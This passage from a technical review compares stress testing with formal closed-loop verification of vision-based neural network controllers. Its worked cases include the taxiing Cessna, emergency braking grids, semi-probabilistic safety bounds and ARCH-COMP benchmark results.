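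These results do not directly contradict *WorldFailBench*. In its RoboTwin tests, the success-rate correlations of the six models other than DW05 ranged from −0.31 to 0.26, so most of those models got success rates wrong as well as failures. Zhang and colleagues also calculate correlations within each task and then average them, whereas *DreamTrue* pools tasks, so its model can score well partly by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. But Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the training data matters a great deal and a tester should choose a world model trained on failures.

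Generation settings also affect how well generated results match real ones. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models reversed the real ranking of two policies when they used only two sampling steps per generation. A tester who speeds up generation to make a search practical should therefore check the match again. Some comparisons also use little real data. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses five real runs per task and policy, and finds that both of its world models made the tasks easier than they really were.

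### Replaying failures in the reference environment

A practical way to check a failure found in a generated world is to replay it in the environment that the generator imitates. Choromanski and colleagues did this after searching for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes. The generated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it when told to close the laptop. When they rebuilt these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. They do not report how many of the unsafe behaviours did not recur.

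Replay is harder for the taxiing Cessna because X-Plane has no setting that corresponds to a latent value. Repeating the recorded steering commands would only show that those commands take the aircraft off the runway. The controller has to steer using X-Plane's own images, from the same starting position, with the lighting and the point along the runway chosen to resemble the generated images. If the aircraft leaves the runway again, the failure also occurs in X-Plane, though not necessarily on a real runway.

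If a failure found in a generated world does not recur when a tester replays it in the world being imitated, the generator may have invented the failure, or the tester may not have recreated the view that caused it. The robot may also have succeeded by chance. A robot that fails one time in five from a given start will succeed in a single replay 80% of the time, and the tester needs 14 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

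Replaying failures found in the generated world cannot uncover the failures that world missed. To find those, the tester has to collect failures in the reference environment and check whether the generated world reproduces them. *WorldFailBench* does this with policies that fail often. They failed in 22–72% of runs on the real humanoid, so 50 runs gave plenty of failures to compare.

If a policy fails only once in 1,000 runs, 50 reference runs have about a 5% chance of including a failure. In that case, a tester could use adaptive stress testing to collect failures in the reference simulator, then start the world model from the same scenes. A proof could instead assume a limit on how far real images can differ from generated ones, but that limit also has to come from recorded images.

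## How are image-based controllers formally verified in closed loop?

A failure search tries only some of the images that a surrogate camera can make, but formal verification has to account for all of them, from every starting state in a given region. Katz and colleagues built their runway generator for verification. They joined it to the taxi controller to form a single network that computes a steering angle from four inputs: the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, its heading θ and the two latent variables. The verifier therefore only has to cover ranges of four numbers.

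The goal was to prove that the aircraft never strays more than 10 m from the centreline, the distance to the runway's edge, and that the controller always brings it close to the centreline.

### Steering limits for 16,384 cells

The grid covers positions up to 11 m on either side of the centreline and headings up to 30° either way. Katz and colleagues divided each range into 128 equal parts, which gives 16,384 cells. Each cell covers about 17 cm of position and 0.47° of heading.

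For each cell, a neural network verifier computes the lowest and highest steering angles that the controller can command across all states in the cell and all latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. The verifier passes whole ranges of values through the network layer by layer, which gives limits that contain every possible angle but are often too wide. It therefore splits the inputs into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation until each limit is accurate to within 0.0001.

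The steering limits determine where the aircraft can go next. With one-second steps, the surrogate's equations of motion limit the new position p′ and heading θ′ as follows:

p_min + 5 sin θ_min ≤ p′ ≤ p_max + 5 sin θ_max

θ_min + tan φ_min ≤ θ′ ≤ θ_max + tan φ_max,

where φ is the steering angle and the tangents are converted from radians to degrees.

For example, one cell covers positions from 2.92 to 3.09 m and headings from −4.69° to −4.22°, where the aircraft is already pointing back towards the centreline. If the verifier finds that the steering angle must lie between −2° and 1° (limits invented for this example), then one second later the position is between 2.51 and 2.73 m and the heading is between −6.69° and −3.22°. This rectangle overlaps two columns and nine rows of the grid, so the cell has 18 possible successors.

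### Working backwards and forwards

To find the safe starting cells, Katz and colleagues work backwards from failure. They mark every cell beyond 10 m, then every cell with at least one marked successor, and continue until there is nothing left to mark. As a formula, F(c) is 1 for the cells beyond 10 m, and for every other cell

F(c) = max over successors c′ of F(c′).

An unmarked cell is proved safe for a run of any length, because no cell reachable from it is marked. A marked cell is inconclusive. The aircraft may really be able to leave the runway from there, or the steering limits may be too loose to rule it out.

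The region proved safe spans the full width of the runway as long as the aircraft starts with a reasonably small heading error. The inconclusive cells on the runway lie near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little room to turn back.

The proof of convergence works forwards from every cell that overlaps the region within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of its direction. It repeatedly replaces the current set of cells with all their successors. The set shrinks towards the centre and stops changing after 16 seconds. Every successor of a cell in this final set is also in the set, so the controller brings the aircraft close to the centreline within 16 seconds and keeps it there.

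Both proofs allow the latent values to change at every step, so they also cover runs in which the runway's appearance flickers. But they cover only images that the generator can make, and its training images all came from one 200 m stretch of runway. Both proofs assume that the aircraft keeps a constant speed and follows the two equations of motion exactly.

### Why the bounds grow loose

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) repeated the taxi proof in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Their reachable set stopped changing after 22 seconds rather than 16, and the final set contained 661 cells, about 4% of the grid. Simulated runs ended in a much smaller area, and the researchers traced the excess in the computed set to two causes.

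First, the calculation doesn't keep track of which steering angle belongs to which state. If we ignore position and assume that the network estimates the heading perfectly, the steering law is φ = −0.44θ, so one second later the heading is about θ − 0.44θ, or 0.56θ. The headings in a cell 0.47° wide should therefore end up in a range 0.26° wide.

The interval calculation instead adds the largest steering angle to the largest heading, although the controller commands that angle only at the smallest heading. This gives a width of 0.47° + 0.21° = 0.68°, or 2.6 times the true width. If the calculation continued from that whole range, the width would grow by 44% every second instead of shrinking by 44%.

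Cutting the result back into small cells prevents this runaway growth, because each cell gets its own steering limits. But it causes the other kind of error, because a cell counts as reachable even if the aircraft can reach only one corner of it, and the next step then starts from the whole cell. Cai and colleagues call this the multi-step error because it builds up each time the calculation rounds its result out to full cells.

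Rounding distorts the result most when the state changes little between steps. Cai and colleagues also studied a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle and takes 20 images per second. Each of their cells covers 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 15 mm between images, but each rounding can put it up to 0.6 m closer to the obstacle and raise its speed back to 0.3 m/s. After enough steps, a car almost stationary 60 m away appears able to hit the obstacle.

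Cai and colleagues could not prove that any starting cell of this braking system was safe using one-step calculations. Taking only five or ten images per second made the car slightly less safe in simulation but much easier to verify, because the calculation rounded less often. The share of starts that a method can prove safe therefore depends partly on how well the method suits the system, and a controller that is easier to verify is not always better.

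### Keeping state and action together

Cai and colleagues reduce the one-step error by adding the equations of motion to the combined network. The verifier then bounds the next state directly, without treating the steering angle as a separate range. In the example above, a calculation that accounts for how the steering angle depends on the state gives the correct width of 0.26°.

Their first attempt on the taxi task failed because the verifier α,β-CROWN started with a range of steering angles that extended past 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They switched to nnenum, which divides the network's behaviour into pieces where the output is a linear function of the input, and keeps each piece's function. They then approximated the sine and tangent by straight lines and added a margin for the largest possible error. For one sample cell, this reduced the number of successors from 18 to 13.

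Chaining two copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one larger network reduces the multi-step error. The verifier then analyses two seconds of taxiing at once and rounds to cells only at the end. The state after the first second still needs its own check, because an aircraft could leave the runway and come back.

| Method | Cells reachable from one sample cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Time until the set stops changing | Computing time |
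|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 55 | 661 | 22 s | not reported |
| State and action linked, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 hours |
| State and action linked, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

Analysing two steps at a time instead of one shrinks the final set by almost two thirds, but takes 77 times as much computing time. The times are rough because the work ran on several machines with different hardware. Each further step would add another copy of the networks and two more latent variables, and Cai and colleagues did not go beyond two steps for the taxi task.

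The original method had already proved that this controller keeps the aircraft on the runway, but the tighter bounds were needed when Cai and colleagues made the problem harder. With cells twice as large in each direction, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less-trained controller, both new methods could prove this, but the original could not.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* adds a method that calculates forwards from the start to find the states the system could reach at an intermediate step, and backwards from the collision to find the states at that step from which a crash is still possible. If the two sets do not overlap, the start is safe. Neither calculation has to cover the whole run, so less error builds up. Together with finer splitting of the cells, this method settled every cell that Cai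 and colleagues had left undecided in the greyscale version of their braking system.

### Random starts and worst-case images

A grid is impractical for a system with many state variables, such as a drone whose position and orientation are described by seven numbers. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the grid with a random sample of starting states. For each sampled state, they still try to prove safety for every image the camera might record. They call this semi-probabilistic verification because only the part about starting states is statistical.

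The proof also makes some allowance for the difference between real and generated images. It assumes that for every state and every viewing condition, some latent value brings the generated image within a distance ε of the real one. At each step, the verifier then considers

- every state the vehicle could be in by then;
- every image the generator can make for those states;
- every image within ε of one of those.

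If the assumption holds, the real image is always among the images the verifier considers, so the real next state is always among the computed next states. This is true at every step, so the real run stays inside the computed set for the K steps the verifier calculates. If that set contains no unsafe state, the vehicle is safe from that start for K steps.

Suppose the verifier succeeds for V out of N randomly drawn starts. With a confidence of 1 − δ, the probability that a new start from the same distribution is safe for K steps is at least

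V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

If 980 of 1,000 starts are verified and δ is 0.05, the square root is √(3.69/2,000), or 0.043. The bound is 0.98 − 0.043 = 0.937, so with 95% confidence, at least 93.7% of starts are safe.

The formula works for any distribution of starting states, but it is more conservative than necessary. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which is equally general here, gives about 97.1% for the same result. The difference grows when nearly every start is verified. Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts, for which the formula subtracts 0.030 and so cannot give more than 97.0%. If all 2,000 were verified, the exact calculation would give 99.85%, which still allows for one unsafe start in about 670.

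### Experiments with semi-probabilistic verification

Ma and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane, a car following its lane in CARLA, a simulated drone avoiding an obstacle, and a one-tenth-scale physical car in a model city. The drone's controller takes greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the others take images of 8 by 16 pixels. All the generators have ten latent variables. For the model city, they trained the CARLA generator further on 400 hand-labelled photographs.

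They also trained the controllers to be easier to verify. Training begins with a controller that already works and adds a penalty based on how far the verifier's bounds extend from the target after K steps. It focuses on the starting states that are hardest to verify, and K increases during training. In all four settings, the verifier could guarantee a higher probability of safety for these controllers than for controllers from three existing safe-training methods. One of those methods, VSRL, could not train a drone controller because it requires a proof over every possible input image.

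This comparison shows which controllers are easiest to prove safe, not necessarily which are safest. A controller that never crashes can still get a low bound if its network is hard to analyse.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that every real image is within ε of a generated one. To check it, Ma and colleagues searched for the latent values that best reproduce each test image. The average squared error fell quickly as they increased the number of latent variables from 2 to 64, but a small average error does not guarantee that every image is within ε.

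The safety limits also extend beyond the range of the training data. In the taxi experiment, the aircraft counts as safe up to 12.5 m from the centreline, but the generator's training images came from within 10 m. In CARLA, the corresponding figures are 1 m and 0.8 m. A proof for a run that goes beyond the training range depends on the generator being accurate at positions that were not in its training data.

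A larger ε would cover poorer matches, but it would make proofs much harder. With an ε of 0.32 in Euclidean distance, the proof would have to hold even if every image contained patterns like those Julian and colleagues used to steer the Cessna off the taxiway.

### One image for each state

Geng and colleagues call their generator without latent variables a deterministic world model. To train it, they cover small patches of each real image in turn and measure how much the controller's action changes. They then give more weight to errors in patches that affect the action. They also add a separate penalty when the generated image leads to a different action from the real one.

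The model was tested on a braking car in CARLA and on three standard control tasks: CartPole, MountainCar and swinging a pendulum. For each set of starting states, the verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the robustness value. A lower bound of at least zero proves that the requirement holds, and a negative upper bound proves a violation. Otherwise the set is unresolved.

The intervals between the two bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a conditional GAN that has two latent variables. In CartPole, the average width fell from 0.963 to 0.014. Nearly all of that reduction came from dropping the latent variables, since a version trained without the action penalty reached 0.015. The penalty mainly made the model more faithful, cutting the average error in the controller's action from 0.248 to 0.018 in MountainCar.

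Geng and colleagues also improved how the verifier splits unresolved cells. Some of these cells contain both safe and unsafe starting states, which the verifier has to separate. In others, every starting state has the same outcome, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. To decide how to split these loose cells, the verifier compares halving the cell along each state variable. It simulates a run from the centre of each half, adds up the differences between the actions in the two runs, and chooses the variable with the largest total.

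This matters for variables that a single image does not show, such as the speed of the cart in the cart-and-pole system. The speed changes where the cart appears in later images. An older rule, based only on how each variable affects the current action, never cut cells by the cart's speed and left 86% of the starting volume unresolved. The new rule made 34% of its cuts by speed.

With 800 seconds of computing, the new rule left 8.18% of CartPole's starting volume unresolved, compared with 21.88% when every split halved all four variables. Both figures use the deterministic model, so the improvement comes from the splitting, not from the missing latent variables. A four-variable version of the braking task remained much harder, with 55.55% unresolved. All of these proofs cover only 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds for CartPole and two seconds for the braking car.

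### What a deterministic model leaves out

The bounds are tighter partly because the proof covers less. With one image per state, the proof covers one appearance of the scene and does not apply to any other light, weather or road surface. This limitation does not show up in the control tasks, because their simulator draws the same image whenever the cart and pole are in the same position. A latent variable has no variation in appearance to represent in these tasks, so it only widens the bounds.

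On a runway, by contrast, the state given to the taxi generator does not determine whether the camera records a painted dash or a gap. A network trained to produce a single image for each state and reduce squared pixel error tends to output the average of the two, a faint dash that the camera never records. A proof that uses this image could fail to cover either real view.

Adding the distance along the runway to the state would solve this but would enlarge the state space to verify. Shadows, skid marks and wet tarmac would still be missing. Geng and colleagues say that their model may struggle with large changes in lighting.

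*Stochastic World Models* uses physical latent variables, such as the sun's altitude, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. Using physical variables need not make the images worse. The paper's smallest taxi model, with 50,000 parameters, reproduced unseen runway images slightly more accurately than Katz and colleagues' 232,000-parameter generator, with average errors of 0.037 and 0.041. However, the paper verifies only the braking task, so it does not show how tight a taxi proof with this model would be.

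### Proofs without an image generator

If a scene is simple enough, its image can be computed from geometry without a learned generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes an earlier tool for landing aircraft, NNLander-VeriF, that works this way. The tool derives exact limits on the image for a continuous range of camera positions, but the only change it allows is a rotation combined with a shift.

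Their own method lets each object in the scene move separately. For a two-link robot arm, it takes a range of joint angles and calculates limits on each pixel's brightness as each link turns. It then layers the links over the background, passes the pixel limits through the controller and calculates the possible next states. With 100-by-100-pixel colour images, bounding the image took about 26 seconds, and the limits on the arm's position stayed useful for several steps. They loosened over time and tended to be looser for larger images.

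These limits contain every image the simulator can draw, so there is no learned camera model to check for accuracy. However, an engineer has to describe every object and how it moves, which is feasible for a drawn arm on a plain background but much harder for a runway with tyre marks and moving shadows.

A perception contract specifies how accurate the network's estimates must be, so the verifier doesn't have to model images. It might require the heading estimate to be within 5° of the true heading whenever the aircraft is on the runway. The verifier then proves that the vehicle is safe for any estimates that satisfy the contract. Someone must still show that the network meets the contract. If the evidence is a set of test images, the guarantee depends on how well those images represent what the camera will see in use.

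The last approach assumes the network will sometimes be wrong and calculates how often its errors lead to failure. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for Boeing's taxiing network in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They divided positions and headings into a few classes and counted how often the network confused one class with another on test images. They then used these frequencies in place of the network in a probabilistic model of the taxiing aircraft, and a program called a model checker computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway.

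This requires no image generator and works for a network of any size. But as with missed detections, a model that treats errors as independent can greatly underestimate the probability of a long run of them.

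## What do stress testing and verification each establish about the same controller?

A stress test made the taxiing Cessna veer off course, and a later proof showed that a controller built on the same neural network keeps the aircraft on the runway. The results are compatible because the test and the proof covered different images and differed in how the aircraft steered, moved and started.

### One network, two results

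The two studies differ mainly in the images they consider. Julian and colleagues altered pictures from X-Plane and found failures only when the limit on the change to each pixel was at least 0.028. Katz and colleagues considered only the images that their generator can make when both latent variables lie between −0.8 and 0.8. For any given state, those images form a two-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of pixel values. Altering an image's pixels almost always moves it off that surface, where the proof no longer applies.

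The steering laws also differ, largely in their units and sign conventions. The stress test used a rudder command of 0.015d + 0.008θ, and the proof used a steering angle of −0.74d − 0.44θ degrees. Apart from the sign, the two would nearly match if a rudder command of 1 turned the front wheel by about 50°, although the proof's law gives position about 10% less weight relative to heading. The test simulated the aircraft's motion in X-Plane, while the proof used two equations that assume a constant speed and an immediate response to steering.

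The starting states probably matter least. The tree search began near the centreline, and the proof covers the full width of the runway for reasonably small heading errors. The deep Q-learning runs began with heading errors of up to 20°, so some of them may have started in cells where the proof was inconclusive.

Katz and colleagues took their training images from a 200 m stretch starting about 300 m along the runway, and the stress test may have used a different stretch. But the painted dashes are unlikely to explain the different results. The disturbed aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed the centreline in a gap between dashes, but the latent variables can produce a gap at any moment, so the proof should cover undisturbed views of the gaps.

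Julian and colleagues wrote that for image-based systems in the real world, proving that failures never occur "is intractable or impossible". The later proof is consistent with that view because it concerns generated images. Katz and colleagues criticised the stress test for covering only noise and missing changes such as lighting and skid marks, but their own generator also covers little of that variation.

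### When a failing run refutes a proof

A closed-loop proof applies to every run that meets three conditions:

- The starting state s₀ lies in the region proved safe.
- Each image oₜ belongs to O(sₜ), the set of images that the proof allows in state sₜ.
- Each new state follows from the equations of motion f and the controller C, so that sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(oₜ)).

If a run meets all three conditions and still fails, either the proof is wrong or the simulation of that run contains an error. If a failing run breaks one of the conditions, the proof can still be right.

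An engineer could find out which condition a failing run of the taxi controller breaks by comparing the steering angle at each second with the range the verifier calculated for the aircraft's current cell. The controller has no memory, so an image affects the run only through the steering angle.

A run that starts in a cell proved safe can fail only if, in at least one step, the steering angle falls outside its range or the aircraft moves in a way the equations rule out. Otherwise, each cell along the run would be a possible successor of the one before, and the verifier, working backwards from the failure, would have marked all of them, including the first. An out-of-range angle means the image set is too small, while a movement the equations rule out means the motion model is wrong.

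A proof could conflict with the stress test if it covered a larger set of images, including generated images with every pixel changed by up to 0.028. If the generator and the equations matched X-Plane closely, no such proof could exist for starts near the centreline, because the stress test found a failure from there. Katz and colleagues list this combination of generated images and pixel noise as future work, and the semi-probabilistic method of Ma and colleagues already makes a similar allowance.

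### A grid of 10,000 starting cells

Cai and colleagues' emergency braking system allows a more direct comparison because they applied simulation and verification to the same image generator, equations of motion and starting states. They divided the starting states into a grid of 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed.

Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell, 50 million in total, and counted a cell as unsafe if any run crashed. They then tried to prove the other cells safe by calculating one, two or three control steps ahead before rounding the result out to whole cells. A cell with neither a crash nor a proof remains undecided.

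| Controller | Images per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, one step | Proved safe, two steps | Proved safe, three steps | Open after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer | 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

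(The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 images per second. The table follows the main text.)

At 20 images per second, 38.7% of the cells remained open, compared with 7.4% at 10 images per second and 3.5% at five. The slower controllers were slightly worse, with 1.7% and 4.4% more unsafe cells.

The number of cells proved safe depends almost entirely on how much driving time each calculation covers. When it covers 0.1 seconds, 384 cells were proved safe using two steps at 20 images per second, and 390 using one step at 10. When it covers 0.2 seconds, the counts were 2,892 using two steps at 10 images per second and 2,859 using one step at five. By this pattern, six steps at 20 images per second, which cover 0.3 seconds, might prove about 5,700 cells safe, but Cai and colleagues found more than three steps impractical.

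The transformer controller took 10 images per second, so it should be compared with the second row of the table, where the results are almost identical. Comparing it with the first row would wrongly make it seem much easier to verify than the convolutional controller. Its three-step proofs took about 3,600 hours of computing, compared with 374 hours for the convolutional controller.

Most of the 3,868 open cells were probably safe. *Stochastic World Models*, which later settled all of them, reports crashes in only one more cell than Cai and colleagues found. The cells were therefore left open mainly because the proof method was limited, not because the controller was dangerous there. We also learn little about the controller from the unsafe cells, because nearly all of them contain a starting state from which no controller could stop in time.

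A single crash in a cell proved safe would have shown that the two methods contradicted each other and exposed an error. The three counts add up to exactly 10,000, so no cell had both a crash and a proof of safety.

Both methods examined the controller on a narrow range of images, so their agreement doesn't rule out failures outside that range. Cai and colleagues trained the generator with four latent variables drawn from a standard normal distribution, but limited each to ±0.01 for the analysis. Only about one in 250 million random draws from the training distribution has all four values in that range. The proofs therefore cover a camera whose images hardly vary at a given distance, and a wider range would probably have left more cells open.

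### What 5,000 runs without a crash show

If a randomly chosen run from a cell crashes with probability p, the chance of seeing no crash in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 5,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0006. After 5,000 runs without a crash, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below about 0.06%. The limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a crash.

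This limit applies to one cell at a time, so with 10,000 cells, some of the limits may be wrong. The limit must rise to about 0.24% to hold in every cell at once with 95% confidence.

The limit also depends on how the tester samples the runs. Here the starts were random points in the cell, and the latent values stayed within the narrow range, so the result doesn't apply to a real road, where the light varies and some starting speeds are more common than others.

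A crash probability of 0.06% could come from a very small set of starting states. If only one corner of a cell were unsafe, that corner would measure about 1.5 cm by 0.7 cm/s. Missing it matters little if it lies at the edge of a region already known to be dangerous.

Rare sequences of images are a more serious gap in stress testing. Suppose a crash happens only if one latent variable stays above zero for 20 images in a row, which is one second of driving. If the simulator draws a new value for each image, this happens about once in a million runs, so 5,000 runs would have a 99.5% chance of missing it. On a real road, the same condition might persist for a whole drive. A proof covers every sequence, however unlikely.

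The 3/n rule requires independent random runs, so it doesn't apply to a guided search. Julian and colleagues' tree search chose each run based on earlier ones, and it found no failure at a pixel bound of 0.027. This is some evidence that failures at that bound are hard to find, but it gives no upper limit on their probability.

### Small controllers with proofs and counterexamples

For controllers that read a few numbers instead of an image, tools can often find a violation, or prove that none exists, within seconds. An annual competition runs several tools on the same networks and hardware. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, compared five tools on 12 benchmark systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, repeated the comparison with four of the tools and found almost the same set of solved and unsolved cases.

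One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a neural-network version of an aircraft collision avoidance system. Once per second, it advises a pilot whether to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 ft above another aircraft and is already descending. The vertical distance between the two aircraft must stay above 100 ft at each of the next ten seconds.

Five of the nine possible advisories leave the pilot a choice of accelerations. The tools therefore considered one pilot who always picks the middle value and another who always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. All the tools that tried a given case agreed on the result:

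| Initial descent | Pilot picks the middle value | Pilot picks the worst value |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violation found | Violation found |

At 22.5 ft/s, there is both a proof and a counterexample for the same networks and starting states. The results are compatible because they assume different disturbances, as with the taxi controller. In 2026, the tool CORA took 0.13 seconds to produce the proof and 0.06 seconds for the counterexample.

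The violations at higher speeds don't show that the networks gave bad advice, because even the strongest advisory can't always prevent them. Advisories allow an upward acceleration of at most a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². Even with that acceleration from the start, an aircraft that begins 129 ft above the other, descending at 25.5 ft/s, would be only 99.5 ft above it after two seconds. At 28.5 ft/s, no starting position in the range can meet the requirement. A violation is also not a near-collision, because the aircraft still have at least 15 seconds before they meet horizontally.

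A different model of the control loop can also reverse a result. In another benchmark, a neural network must bring a pendulum close enough to upright within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools in 2026 proved that it does, assuming the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes the command changes continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain that immrax solves a different problem from the other tools. They list a spacecraft-like attitude controller as a second such case, but the table of results for that case disagrees with the description of immrax's run.

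The competition also shows how much the cost of a proof can vary. The table gives the 2026 times in seconds for three tools:

| Controller | Result | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum, command held for 0.05 s | Proved | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | Violation found | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | Proved by two tools | no result | 67 | 825 |
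| Robot navigation, standard training | Proved by two tools | 412 | 135 | no result |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | Proved by two tools | 33 | 3,466 | no result |

For the double pendulum, one failing run was enough to show that the "more robust" controller violates its requirement, while CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 225 pieces to prove that the other controller meets its own. The "more robust" controller failed partly because its requirement was stricter, so the result doesn't show that it is the worse of the two.

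JuliaReach's simulations suggested that the quadrotor controller works, but the tool could prove this only for a starting region 100 times smaller in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume. An engineer told only that the controller was proved to work could greatly overestimate what the proof covers.

### The methods side by side

| | Stress testing | Closed-loop verification |
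|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | A simulator that can run the controller, a definition of failure and, for the most likely failure, a probability model of the disturbances | The network's weights, equations of motion, a model of the camera images, and limits on the starting states and disturbances |
| If it succeeds | It finds a failing run that anyone with the simulator can replay | It proves that no run within the stated limits fails |
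| If it does not | Random runs give an upper limit on the failure probability; a guided search gives none | Nothing follows, because the system may be safe or unsafe |
| Cost for the taxi task | 1–6 hours with tree search, 24–36 hours with deep Q-learning | 51 hours with one-step calculations, 3,955 hours with two steps |
| Scale | Whole driving systems and detailed simulators, including compiled programs | Image controllers with two to four state variables in most studies; up to 12 state variables without images |
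| Dependence on a surrogate camera | None if the original simulator draws the images, but the simulator may still differ from reality | Usually complete, since the proof covers only images that the surrogate can make |

The running times in the table come from Julian and colleagues for the tests and from Cai and colleagues for the proofs. They can't be compared fairly, because the computers differed and the proofs involved a harder problem about thousands of starting cells.

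The competition tools can handle a quadrotor with 12 state variables partly because they start from small regions instead of covering the whole state space with a grid. Even so, none of the networks in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

### Using tests and proofs together

Several tools run simulations before attempting a proof. CORA, for example, starts with random simulations. If one violates the requirement, CORA rechecks it with a calculation that accounts for the simulation's numerical error. It attempts a full proof only if no simulation fails. Simulations come first because a single counterexample rules out a proof, so the tool doesn't need to attempt one.

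Simulation can also help choose what to prove. For each cell of the braking grid, Cai and colleagues simulated runs to see which cells the car reached next. They then used the verifier to try to prove that the car could not leave that range of cells, and widened the range until the proof succeeded. A poor sample of runs makes this process slower but can't make the final proof wrong.

Geng and colleagues use simulations to guide verification. They fit a Gaussian process, the statistical model that Moss and colleagues used to map runway detection failures, to the robustness values of simulated runs. The model predicts the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states, so the program can split a cell along that boundary and choose which cells to check first. Here too, only verification can establish that a cell is safe or unsafe, so a wrong prediction slows the process but doesn't affect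 whether its conclusions are correct.

In the taxi stress test, the help ran the other way, as a verifier chose the most harmful pixel changes for each image.

Proofs can also reduce the number of cells that need testing. For the braking controller that takes five images per second, the three-step calculations left only 348 cells unresolved. Spreading 50 million runs over those cells alone would give each about 144,000 runs instead of 5,000. If no run in a cell crashed, the upper limit on that cell's failure probability would be about 0.002% instead of 0.06%.

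Tests are most useful to a proof when they check its assumptions. For the taxi controller, a tester could search X-Plane for ordinary images that produce a steering angle outside the range calculated for the aircraft's cell. The search doesn't require complete runs, so it could quickly cover other stretches of runway, times of day and kinds of weather. Such an image would identify a condition that the proof doesn't cover, though it would not prove that the aircraft can leave the runway. The tester could then start full runs under that condition to see whether the aircraft recovers.
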